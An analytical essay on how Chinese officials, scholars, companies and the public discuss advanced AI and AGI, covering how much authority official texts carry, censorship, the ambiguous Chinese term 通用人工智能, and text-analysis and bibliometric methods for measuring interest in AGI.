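# How Chinese officials, experts and the public see advanced AI and artificial general intelligence

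## Who speaks for China on advanced AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Chinese leaders, scientists, company founders and office workers all talk about AGI, or the AI that might lead to it, but in different places, to different audiences and with different things at stake. Writers abroad often treat them as a single speaker and say that "China" wants AGI, fears it or has no interest in it.

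The merging affects debates about whether to slow AI development. The American journalist Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that when he talks to people about AI safety, he often hears that the United States must slow down, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. People who make this argument need to know whose intentions in China they are describing and what evidence they have.

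### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Some researchers think AGI could lead to it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in capability driven by that loop. Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future.

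These ideas often appear together, but none implies the others. People could lose control of a system far less capable than AGI. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while machine intelligence was still rudimentary, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. So a Chinese official who mentions loss of control is not necessarily talking about superintelligence or extinction.

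AGI is the most loosely defined of the terms. Chinese companies often have no company-wide definition of it, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, uses it to mean an agent that learns step by step, much as a child does, and complains that most company people who talk about AGI are trying to raise money. Hobbyists can use the term even more loosely. In 2025, Qian went through "Way to AGI", a Chinese community site with more than 2 million visitors, for *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*. She found two articles about AGI as a concept among hundreds of documents, many of which taught beginners to build and sell simple AI products. The meaning of the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is also disputed, because it can mean "general-purpose AI" as well.

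### Four groups and the evidence for each

Qian advises anyone who asks how seriously China takes AGI to settle first what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". Some experts who seem to disagree can both be right because they are describing different groups in China. In Thompson's interviews of September 2026, for example, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, said that China's political leaders do not see each new development in AI as a step towards AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe.

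Officials of the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs) leave the largest written record, including speeches, meeting summaries, plans, regulations and technical standards. These documents rarely show who disagreed with whom. Sheehan describes some of the disagreements in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. After ChatGPT appeared, he writes, China's leaders decided not to leave AI policy mainly to the Cyberspace Administration, a regulator focused on controlling content, and gave a coordinating role to the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planner. The planners have since reportedly become the ones who worry about jobs. Sheehan warns readers to be quite sceptical of this account, and he presents parts of it as rumour.

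For scholars and policy advisers, the evidence comes from papers, signed essays, lectures and interviews, and sometimes from closed discussions. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy people to rank seven risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. The effect on jobs rose from sixth to second, almost level with misinformation. He calls the exercise "very unscientific", and a dozen selected people cannot represent a profession. But they inform regulation and company policy, and the shift matches what he saw in policy documents over the same period.

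Evidence of company views comes from founders' interviews, research papers, earnings calls, conference talks and occasional leaks. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that shows that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Stephen G. reports in *China on AI Job Loss* that a DeepSeek spokesperson told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI would eventually free people from work entirely and "shake society to its core", which is much darker than the usual official tone. But founders are often talking to investors or recruits, and Geopolitechs notes that public remarks about AGI from Chinese companies frequently reflect one person's opinion.

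The public's views are the hardest to determine. Researchers can draw on surveys, interviews, search data, jokes, online complaints and court cases. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, from June 2026, uses most of these. It cites a September 2025 Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 internet users, in which nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. Such figures are subject to survey biases, and they combine people in very different positions. A graduate looking for a first office job, for example, has more to fear from today's AI than a cook does. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% in the United States.

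The four groups also influence one another. In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter accusing technology firms with robotaxis of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the complaint spread across Chinese social media. Several influential policy people later told Sheehan, separately, that this episode made officials take job losses from AI seriously.

### How much weight an official text carries

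Foreign-policy analysts worked out most of the rules for reading Chinese official texts. *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, a 2012 study by Swaine, takes the central rule from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China: a text has as much authority as the institution that issues it. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the newspaper and, through it, the Party's Central Committee, while a professor's signed article in the same newspaper represents only the professor. Applied to AI, the rule gives roughly this order.

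| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress report and the leader's speeches | The Party's General Secretary; for the report, also the Central Committee | The broadest lines of policy, in general language |
| Politburo readouts | The Party's top leadership, with the General Secretary in the chair | Current priorities and shifts in emphasis |
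| State Council documents, such as the AI Plus plan of August 2025 | China's cabinet | Targets and instructions for ministries and local governments |
| Ministry frameworks and technical standards | One ministry, regulator or standards body | Practical detail, sometimes voluntary at first |
| Party journals | The author, who may be Xi Jinping or a junior researcher | Doctrine if Xi is the author, otherwise a position in a debate |
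| Newspaper commentaries | The newspaper for an editorial, the writer for a signed piece | Arguments that editors find acceptable or useful |
| Scholars' essays | The scholar | Ideas in circulation |

In *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, Snape calls the Congress report arguably the most important of all Party documents, but it is also very general. More authoritative sources tend to be less detailed, and someone who wants to know what a company must do next month will learn more from a technical standard than from Xi. The detail can take years to arrive. Sheehan traces the duty to label AI-generated content to a regulation of autumn 2021 that the authorities hardly enforced, and they did not settle the rule in full until autumn 2025.

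Politburo readouts, the official summaries of the leadership's meetings, appear often and carry great weight. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes how the line set at these meetings passes down into policy and implementation. Wang's *Reading the July Politburo Meeting* (2026) explains that a phrase such as "the meeting emphasized" generally goes back to the remarks of the most senior person present, and that the readout presents those remarks as the collective view. Outsiders do not know how much of a meeting the drafters left out, so analysts compare each readout with an earlier one of the same kind and look for changed verbs and missing phrases. Wang thinks this method is worthwhile but gives only probable conclusions, because a phrase may have been cut in editing without any change in policy.

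On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to an anonymous analyst writing for ChinaTalk, Party staff choose the lecturer for such sessions and work on the text with him, sometimes for months and through as many as three rehearsals. The analyst writes that a session usually settles the leader's view of a subject and broadcasts it, and that ministries sometimes quote his comments in later policies.

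Nobody in the Chinese system is free to publish a rival to the April readout, but commentaries can disagree with each other. *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, ran an essay on AI and employment by a researcher at a think tank under the National Development and Reform Commission. Geopolitechs places the essay in a school of thought that expects severe job losses, one of several in open dispute. In March 2026, a *People's Daily* commentary argued that AI is not taking people's jobs. Depending on which piece they took for policy, a foreign reader could report that Beijing expects mass unemployment or that it does not.

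Later events support this. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson 2026) describes months of cheerful *People's Daily* articles about new AI occupations, followed by State Council guidelines of 23 October 2026 that told local governments to be prudent about the scope and pace of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries. Someone relying on the newspaper would not have expected the guidelines. The readout has limits too. ChinaTalk's analyst was unsure whether the April session signalled a real change in policy, and would judge the leadership's seriousness about risk by its actions.

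Foreign readers regularly misjudge how authoritative two news sources are. One is the *Global Times*, a mass-market newspaper under *People's Daily*. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) gives examples of Western news organisations quoting the newspaper's combative editorials as the voice of the state, although Miller holds that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. The other is Xinhua, the state news agency, which can put the same logo on Politburo readouts and on its own commentaries, which Miller ranks as low-level.

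### What censorship does to the evidence

The party-state controls much of what the other three groups can say in public. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system that spans public and private domains and is now backed by powerful AI. Control of online discussion was the subject of another Politburo study session in November 2025, which Xinhua summarises in *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). Officials both delete material and steer coverage. According to The China Project, leaked instructions, which are hard to authenticate, often tell editors to run only Xinhua's copy on a sensitive subject.

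Some of this control targets the public mood. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) describes a campaign against influencers whom the authorities accused of spreading antagonism and anxiety, at a time when youth unemployment had reached 18.9%. Jiang's *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the internet regulator announced a month-long campaign against AI misuse, misinformation and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments". Neither campaign targeted discussion of AI risk itself, but a gloomy post about losing one's job to AI comes close to the kind of content they did target. Sheehan also cites an article in which *Science and Technology Daily* told platforms to stop promoting the idea that people who don't use AI will fall behind.

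AI risk is a permitted subject in China. Logogram points out that Chinese scientists have discussed it for years in Chinese, at domestic events, without trying to publicise their remarks abroad, which makes it hard to dismiss them as a show for foreigners. In June 2026 *Workers' Daily*, the official trade-union newspaper, warned that 70 million jobs face displacement and urged regulators to protect workers as AI spreads (Stanciuc 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). Logogram seems right that careful experts avoid contradicting the Party line and some repeat messages on instruction, but that experts have considerable room to say what they think on questions the leadership has not yet settled.

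An observer can learn something from a person's silence only if that person was free to speak and likely to do so, and in China one can seldom be sure of either. After the United States announced its military and diplomatic "pivot" to Asia in 2011, Swaine found only a handful of authoritative Chinese responses and roughly a hundred non-authoritative ones in Party, military and government media. Senior officials plainly had views on the pivot, but Swaine thought it very likely that they had instructions not to comment.

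Someone told Sheehan that taxi drivers in Wuhan had staged a kind of strike by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and then cancelling. He searched online and found no trace of it. It may never have happened, or censors may have removed the discussion, though he thinks such thorough censorship would be unusual. Chinese officials say little about AGI, which leaves a similar gap in information, and Geopolitechs reports that Americans sometimes fill it with speculation about a secret Chinese "Manhattan Project".

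### Who speaks for the West?

"Western discourse" also covers people with very different views. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction about a utopia after AGI has deeply shaped the people who build AI in the West. Many safety researchers instead start from the worry that AGI could go badly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing models more powerful than GPT-4. Huang Tiejun, a prominent Chinese AI scientist, signed it. Academics disagree too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, warn of catastrophe, while their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun thinks such fears are misplaced.

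Governments disagree with one another and with their own specialists. The European Union passed a broad AI Act, while Britain favoured a lighter "pro-innovation" approach. Sheehan reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said losing AI to China would be decisive, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan adds that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept.

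Comparisons of American and Chinese views on AI can easily mismatch the groups involved. Sheehan himself told Thompson that AGI has been the anchor for how "everybody" in the United States sees AI, and contrasted this with the outlook of China's political leadership. His description may well fit the American AI industry, but that industry's closest Chinese counterpart is DeepSeek, while the Politburo's American counterpart is the White House.

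Ordinary Americans often object to local data centres rather than to AGI. ChinaTalk describes a wide backlash in which a single homeowner can refuse to sell or tie up a project in court. In Guizhou, a Chinese province with many data centres, a student researcher heard mostly indifference from residents. They may really be indifferent, but they also have weaker property rights and far fewer ways to object than Americans do.

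## Does the Chinese term for general AI mean AGI, and what can text analysis show?

To measure how often people in China discuss AGI, researchers usually start by searching documents for 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, *tongyong*, mean "general" or "for general use", as in a universal phone charger. The phrase can therefore refer to a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or to a chatbot that drafts letters and writes code. Researchers who count every use as a reference to AGI will find far more interest in AGI in China than those who don't.

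### The dispute over the term

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In an interview with Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they reject doubts that 通用人工智能 means AGI as a misconception. They say Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, that writers use the two terms interchangeably, and that "AGI" often appears in brackets after the Chinese.

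Chinese papers that give the English term in brackets are easy to find. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" after the Chinese term in its abstract. But the brackets only show which English words an author considers equivalent. They don't show how capable a machine the author has in mind, and a Chinese engineer can use both the Chinese and English terms loosely.

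Hannas and Chang had earlier drawn the distinction that they dismiss in the interview. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) argued that the word order matters. They wrote that "general" modifies "intelligence" in "artificial general intelligence", which invites a comparison with the human mind, whereas in the Chinese term it modifies "artificial intelligence", so the term describes a broad kind of AI with no necessary link to human abilities. They concluded from hundreds of Chinese documents that the term covers systems less capable than people as well as those that equal or exceed them. They hoped that 人工通用智能, a rarer form that copies the English word order, would not become common.

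It is hard to hold both positions. In the interview, Hannas and Chang describe AGI as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. A term that also covers less capable systems is not interchangeable with AGI in that sense. CSET's translators have not settled on "AGI" either. Their January 2025 translation of a speech by Zhu Song-Chun is titled *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

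Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, thinks that the few official Chinese texts that use the term 通用人工智能 mostly mean something like "general-purpose AI". His main evidence is the context in which the term appears. Local governments that use it promise support for computing infrastructure, data, foundation models and applications, as they do when writing about ordinary AI. Chan finds nothing in these texts about a radical transformation of society.

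He also cites an official explanation, a *People's Daily* article that defined the term after it was used at a Politburo meeting in April 2023. In Chan's translation, the definition begins "General AI, also known as strong AI" (通用人工智能又称强人工智能). This seems to support Hannas and Chang, because "strong AI" normally means AI with human-level intelligence, and the article adds that general AI can draw inferences in a human-like way. But the article contrasts general AI with specialised AI, which completes one task with one set of algorithms. Its example of general AI is a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task. Many people would have said in 2023 that the best chatbots were already beginning to do this.

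In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" argue over whether China is racing to AGI, and part of their disagreement is about the Politburo's wording. The *People's Daily* definition can't settle that part, because it mixes the term's two senses and because a newspaper article has less authority than the readout it explains.

Chinese scholars have also noticed the ambiguity. Yan's paper on what "general" means in the term, *论通用人工智能之"通"* (2024), separates two uses. Some writers want to distinguish the technology from specialised AI, while others want to claim that it resembles human intelligence, and Yan argues that these aims place different demands on the technology. Liu, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* (2024), describes how three groups talk about general AI. Engineers have no consistent definition or yardstick, promoters overstate what the technology will do for society,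 and humanities scholars criticise its risks on the basis of predictions. Liu advises policymakers to examine all of this talk carefully.

According to a footnote in GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translators choose by context among three English translations of the Chinese term: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Choosing by context seems the only defensible practice, though it makes large-scale counting much harder.

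### One phrase translated both ways

The Beijing city government's 2023 measures on general AI include the phrase 探索通用人工智能新路径. Word for word, it runs "explore general AI new paths". A translator can turn it into either of these:

- "Explore new paths towards artificial general intelligence."
- "Explore new approaches to general-purpose AI."

In the first version, the city wants to reach a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. In the second, it wants researchers to try other ways of building a kind of system that companies already sell. The Chinese has no separate word for "towards", so a translator who chooses AGI adds it, which implies progress to a known end point.

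In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025), Matthew Johnson chooses the first version and reads the term as AGI throughout. The context gives him some support, because the measures tie the new paths to brain-inspired systems and to "embodied" ones, which learn through a body such as a robot's. Researchers often propose both as routes to human-like intelligence. But the same measures also plan for general AI in medicine, finance, government and self-driving cars, which sounds like the second version. A single document may well use the term in both senses.

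Some of Johnson's other examples fit his translation badly. In December 2023, a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" in Inner Mongolia attracted more than 120 companies. Companies can't compete to apply a technology that doesn't exist yet, so the organisers must have meant general-purpose AI or something close to it. News reports contain the same mismatch. In June 2023, Nurmamat's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* described a *People's Daily* commentary as promising to unleash "artificial general intelligence", but the uses the newspaper listed were office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting.

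The dispute resumed in March 2026, when China published its 15th Five-Year Plan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In a forum thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a commenter objected that the same Chinese phrase had been in the country's AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" translates it better. Someone correctly replied that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, which may matter for officials' incentives but doesn't affect the translation.

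These choices influence advice to governments. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee on 16 April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI. Johnson had concluded six months earlier that AGI was an explicit policy goal. Chan's February post and Johnson's article cite several of the same documents.

Some readers take the English letters "AGI" in a Chinese text as a sign that the author means human-level AI. In January 2025 two professors at China's National Defence University, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, published an article on AGI and war in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. A 2026 translation and commentary, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, notes that the Chinese text spells out 通用人工智能 once and then uses only the English acronym. The translator thinks this signals that the professors mean AGI in the transformative sense. The newspaper's introductory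 note supports this reading by describing AGI as intelligence on a par with humans'.

The rest of the page is less consistent. Rong and Hu write that large language models are a representative form of AGI, although no model of January 2025 matched people at most cognitive tasks. In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang describes AI as moving from weak to strong and from specialised to general-purpose, as if these were two separate scales. *People's Daily* had equated strong AI with general AI less than two years before. The acronym is therefore some evidence that a writer means human-level AI, but an explicit definition is much better evidence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gave one in 2025 when he described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities.

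### Counting keywords

The simplest method of text analysis is a keyword count. A researcher chooses a set of documents, lists the words to look for, uses software to count the documents that contain them, and compares the totals across years or groups of authors. The method takes little work, and other people can repeat it. Its two basic errors are false hits, where the word appears in another sense, and misses, where a text discusses the subject in other words.

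Searches for this term often miss relevant texts. An exact search for 通用人工智能 will not find texts that use only the transposed form 人工通用智能, "strong AI" or the English acronym. It would also miss the wording Alibaba's research academy used in June 2021, when it announced that it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model and wrote 通用性的人工智能, with two extra characters in the middle.

Researchers can fix this by searching for more terms, but that also brings in more false hits. Johnson's work, which relies on reading rather than word counts, shows how broad the list of terms could become. At a meeting in June 2025, China's industry ministry told officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). Johnson took the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, although the quoted phrase contains neither 通用人工智能 nor any mention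 of human-level ability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 Chinese policy documents from two years contain 通用人工智能, 100 from the first year and 300 from the second. A careful reader finds that the term means human-level AI in only 120 of them, 60 from each year. It clearly means general-purpose AI in another 200 and could mean either in the remaining 80, of which 70 come from the second year.

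| How the researcher treats the term (invented data) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every use means AGI | 100 | 300 | 400 | Triples |
| Only clear descriptions of human-level AI count | 60 | 60 | 120 | Flat |
| Clear and uncertain cases both count | 70 | 130 | 200 | Nearly doubles |

Both rows cover the same documents, but a headline saying that Chinese officials mention AGI three times as often as a year ago would be accurate under the first rule and false under the second.

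Researchers measure such errors with two figures. Precision is the share of hits that are about the subject, here 120 out of 400, or 30%. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. If 40 other documents discuss human-level AI without the term, recall is 120 out of 160, or 75%. Readers can learn little about AGI from a count published without either figure.

A count also gives every mention the same weight. According to Chan, the 2017 national AI plan contains the term once, in a passing reference to mathematical models and theories. A simple count would score the plan the same as a document devoted to AGI.

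### Coding texts for frames and topics

Researchers usually have human coders decide which 120 documents describe human-level AI. They write a codebook with definitions and examples, have two or more people code the same sample separately, compare the results, revise the unclear rules and then code the rest.

In framing analysis, coders record which problem a text raises, whom or what it blames, and what remedy it recommends. This can separate articles that a keyword count would treat as the same. For example, two articles may both link AI with unemployment, but one may blame firms for cutting staff too fast and call for regulation, while the other blames workers' outdated skills and recommends training.

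Coders often agree by chance, so researchers correct for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two coders each mark 30% of the 400 documents as human-level and give the same answer for 85% of all the documents. Two people who each marked 30% at random would agree on 58%, because 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. Some researchers would accept that figure and others would want at least 0.8. Because the term is ambiguous, a low kappa may also mean that the intended sense is unclear in the documents themselves.

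Topic models use statistics instead of a codebook. The software groups words that tend to appear in the same documents into topics, then estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. A researcher names each topic based on its leading words. This method can cover hundreds of thousands of posts, more than any team of coders could read. But the researcher chooses the names and often the number of topics. A topic named "AI risk" could include both warnings about AI and articles that ridicule those warnings.

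Another difficulty is that Chinese has no spaces between words, so software normally has to divide a text into words before analysing it. If it separates 通用 ("general") from 人工智能 ("AI"), mentions of general AI get lost among the far more numerous mentions of AI. If it keeps the term whole, both senses still share one label, and the model can distinguish them only by the words nearby.

These methods have so far revealed little about Chinese views of AGI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys, while only 4.4% (about 11 studies) analysed social media data and 3.2% (about 8) analysed news media. China was the subject of 8.4% of the studies, and the United States of 28.3%. The reviewers note with some surprise that AGI was almost absent from the empirical work.

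The shortage of studies may be smaller than it appears. Biały and colleagues looked for studies of attitudes, searched Google Scholar and Crossref with English phrases such as "public perception", and finished collecting in March 2025, so they would have missed much Chinese-language scholarship and most studies of policy documents. Still, the literature they found contains few published counts to support confident claims that the Chinese press or users of Weibo, a large Chinese social media site, frame AGI more hopefully than Americans do.

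A good comparison would also have to solve the translation problem. If a researcher searches American newspapers for "artificial general intelligence" and Chinese ones for 通用人工智能, the Chinese search will pick up articles about ordinary office software that the American search leaves out. The extra articles would make China appear keener on AGI, and also calmer about it, because articles about office software are rarely frightening. Hand-coding a few hundred articles from each country would show how large the distortion is, though it would not restore what censors had removed.

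### Counting scientific papers

The most detailed figures on Chinese research related to AGI come from bibliometrics, the counting and sorting of scholarly papers. In a study CSET published in 2023, Hannas, Chang and two colleagues set out to test whether Chinese scientists who said they were working towards general AI were really doing the research. They examined papers that scientists in China wrote between 2018 and 2022. Nearly all of these papers predate the worldwide rush into chatbots, so the study is now a historical record.

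Their procedure had eight steps:

1. Write search terms in Chinese and English.
2. Run them on the internet and in journal databases.
3. Have experts cut the results down to relevant papers.
4. Use details of the chosen papers, such as authors and funding codes, for new searches.
5. Merge the results and match up the names of people and institutions.
6. Assess the papers' content.
7. Identify the main scientists and institutions.
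8. Judge where the field is heading.

The researchers based their searches mainly on a list of a dozen areas where they thought machine learning fell short of human thinking or brain science might help, rather than on the word "AGI". These included memory, reasoning, perception, robotics, brain-like chips and learning from few examples. The first searches returned about 500 papers.

To find the most promising papers, they gave a paper two points if their expert thought it significant and one point each for a good journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. They labelled a paper with three points "interesting" and used its authors' names in a further search. After several more rounds of searching and pruning, they had 850 papers.

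The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors. Peking University appeared on 153 papers, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation on 152 and Tsinghua University on 139. Scientists in China did most of the work, but 66 papers also listed an American affiliation. This was often the University of California, Los Angeles, where Zhu Song-Chun had run a research centre for 18 years. Hannas and his colleagues concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine and deserve to be taken seriously.

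The papers show that many capable Chinese scientists were working on hard problems beyond routine applications, but they are weaker evidence of interest in AGI. Only 61 of the 850, about 7%, dealt with AGI itself. The rest were about what CSET calls precursors, such as robot navigation and brain-like chips, which a scientist can work on without any interest in human-level AI. CSET did not run the same search on American or European papers, so the study can't show that China was unusual.

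The sample also can't show how much of Chinese AI research pointed towards AGI. CSET removed thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and facial recognition, and says the remaining papers do not represent Chinese AI research as a whole. It also admits that the selection relied on expert opinion that outsiders cannot reproduce.

Part of the confirmation is circular. The team searched for papers by leading scientists identified in earlier CSET work, then cited those scientists' presence among the most prolific authors as further support. The 70% share of papers attributed to five Beijing institutions is also probably too high. It is based on a count of 587, which is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals, so any paper written jointly by two of them is counted twice. CSET describes three of the five as closely integrated, so they probably do write papers together.

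The team also had trouble identifying authors by name. English-language journals print Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, often with only an initial for the given name, and many different Chinese names look identical in that form. The team could not match 30% of the first authors in English-language publications with their names in characters. Matching errors can count one scientist as two people, or several scientists as one.

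### A proposed warning system

In 2022, a year before that study, Hannas and colleagues proposed a permanent system for monitoring Chinese research on general AI. They called it a "watchboard", after the warning systems that intelligence analysts use, and built a pilot version. One of their arguments was that good information prevents panic. In the 1950s and 1960s Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist, and the CSET team worried that Chinese boasts about AI could set off a similar arms race.

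The pilot began with a database of Chinese organisations, scientists and their connections. Analysts then drew up a list of keywords in Chinese and English, including the names of selected scientists, and expected it to stay between 100 and 200 terms. Software would periodically search for these terms in the database, in a large collection of scholarly papers, and on websites and news feeds. It would remove duplicates and alert analysts to anything that looked important. The team also wanted to survey AI experts from time to time and use their answers to decide which terms to weight more heavily.

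The watchboard could not measure how close China was to AGI. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged that nobody agrees on the goal and that there is no earlier case to learn from. They aimed instead to record who was taking which steps "as shown by overt expressions and other common measures". The watchboard therefore depends on what scientists call their work. It will flag a laboratory that adopts the term "general AI" for a grant application, and it may miss one that stops using the phrase.

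The CSET team reported one success and one failure. The success was Xiamen University, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project that ended in 2011. A 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects had dropped the university from its list. In 2021 the team searched again and found a new AI institute, a professor who said that solving a known weakness of neural networks was the key to AGI, and joint papers with large technology companies, including 93 with Tencent.

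Hannas and colleagues took this as ample evidence that the university was moving back towards AGI research. They said they had not found a "hot" AGI programme there, but called this likely "a distinction without a difference". That claims more than their method can show. As they say themselves, the joint papers show only that people worked together, and an ordinary AI department at a good university would produce much of the same evidence.

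The keyword system failed to alert the team to important AI developments in Wuhan, although an analyst who knew to look there could have found the city in public sources. In a count of Chinese journal articles on AI, a Wuhan University school ranked first in 2015 with 1,037 papers and second in 2020 with 1,249. The team blamed the lack of a robust monitoring routine and warned against watching only Beijing and Shanghai. CSET later studied the city in *Wuhan's AI Development*, which has a section on its "AGI initiatives".

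### Reading closely

Close reading means reading texts in full to work out how each author uses a term. The reader checks what the author contrasts the term with, which examples follow it, and whether the argument would change without it. This handles ambiguity better than counting words does, but it covers few texts, and two readers may disagree.

Qian's study of the "Way to AGI" wiki combines close reading with simple counts. She used data from September 2025, when the community behind the site claimed 8 million members. She examined both the site's documents and the sources it recommends to readers. Of the 129 foreign sources it recommended, only three focused explicitly on AGI: Goertzel, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. About a third of the 24 sources that the site marked as essential dealt with investment.

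The site also ranked 26 "AI leaders" and printed a quotation from each. Seven were from China, and two of the quotations were about AGI. Even for DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, the site chose a remark about open source as a business strategy.

The same author wrote both articles that dealt with AGI as a concept. The first reviewed 2023 without explaining what AGI is. The second, a forecast for 2024, covered business trends for about 75% of its length and geopolitics for another 20% before turning to who might control AGI. The author then dropped the subject, saying there was "no point simply talking about this problem".

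The guides for beginners did much better than the more serious projects. Volunteers started a database of research papers on AI agents in mid-2023 but abandoned it by December, and a handbook of AI laws from around the world also fell out of date. Qian concludes that for these hobbyists "AGI" stands for the glamour of Western technology and the hope of quick money.

Her findings show that relying on the English acronym can be misleading. The community has the English letters "AGI" in its name, but its members seldom use the term to mean human-level AI. A keyword count would still have placed the wiki among the largest collections of AGI material in China.

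Her study also has limits. An AI model, Claude, first sorted the recommended sources, and she checked some of its work by hand. It is unclear how the site compiles its ranking of leaders, but at least 23 of the 26 had appeared on *Time* magazine's AI lists, so the ranking may reflect *Time*'s choices more than Chinese opinion. The people she studied were hobbyists, not researchers or officials, and many were looking for a new source of income.

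## Is AGI a goal of the Chinese state?

In March 2026 China's legislature approved a five-year plan that contains the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径, roughly "explore development paths for general AI". As in Beijing's 2023 measures, the term could mean AGI or general-purpose AI, so translation alone won't settle whether the state wants AGI. Governments also show what they want through what they fund, the deadlines they give officials and, in the case of AI, how they allocate scarce computing power.

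### The documents in order

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 contains only the passing reference to mathematical models and theories that Chan noted. Johnson's brief for the Jamestown Foundation also quotes a passage in which the drafters ask for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". Johnson thinks the two passages made general intelligence a core research target. That reads a lot into the wording, since neither passage mentions matching human ability. Generalisation is a system's ability to handle cases it did not encounter in training, and engineers want it in face-recognition cameras as well as in AGI.

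In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI and urged scientists to venture into the field's "uncharted zones". Johnson believes the speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI, though he acknowledges that Xi did not use the term.

In April 2023, the Politburo used one sentence of a readout about the economy to ask officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The sentence mentions no target, deadline or ministry. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), a guide for multinational companies by the consultancy Sinolytics, traces growing official interest from the 2017 plan to this Politburo discussion, but notes that China had still not officially made AGI a national goal.

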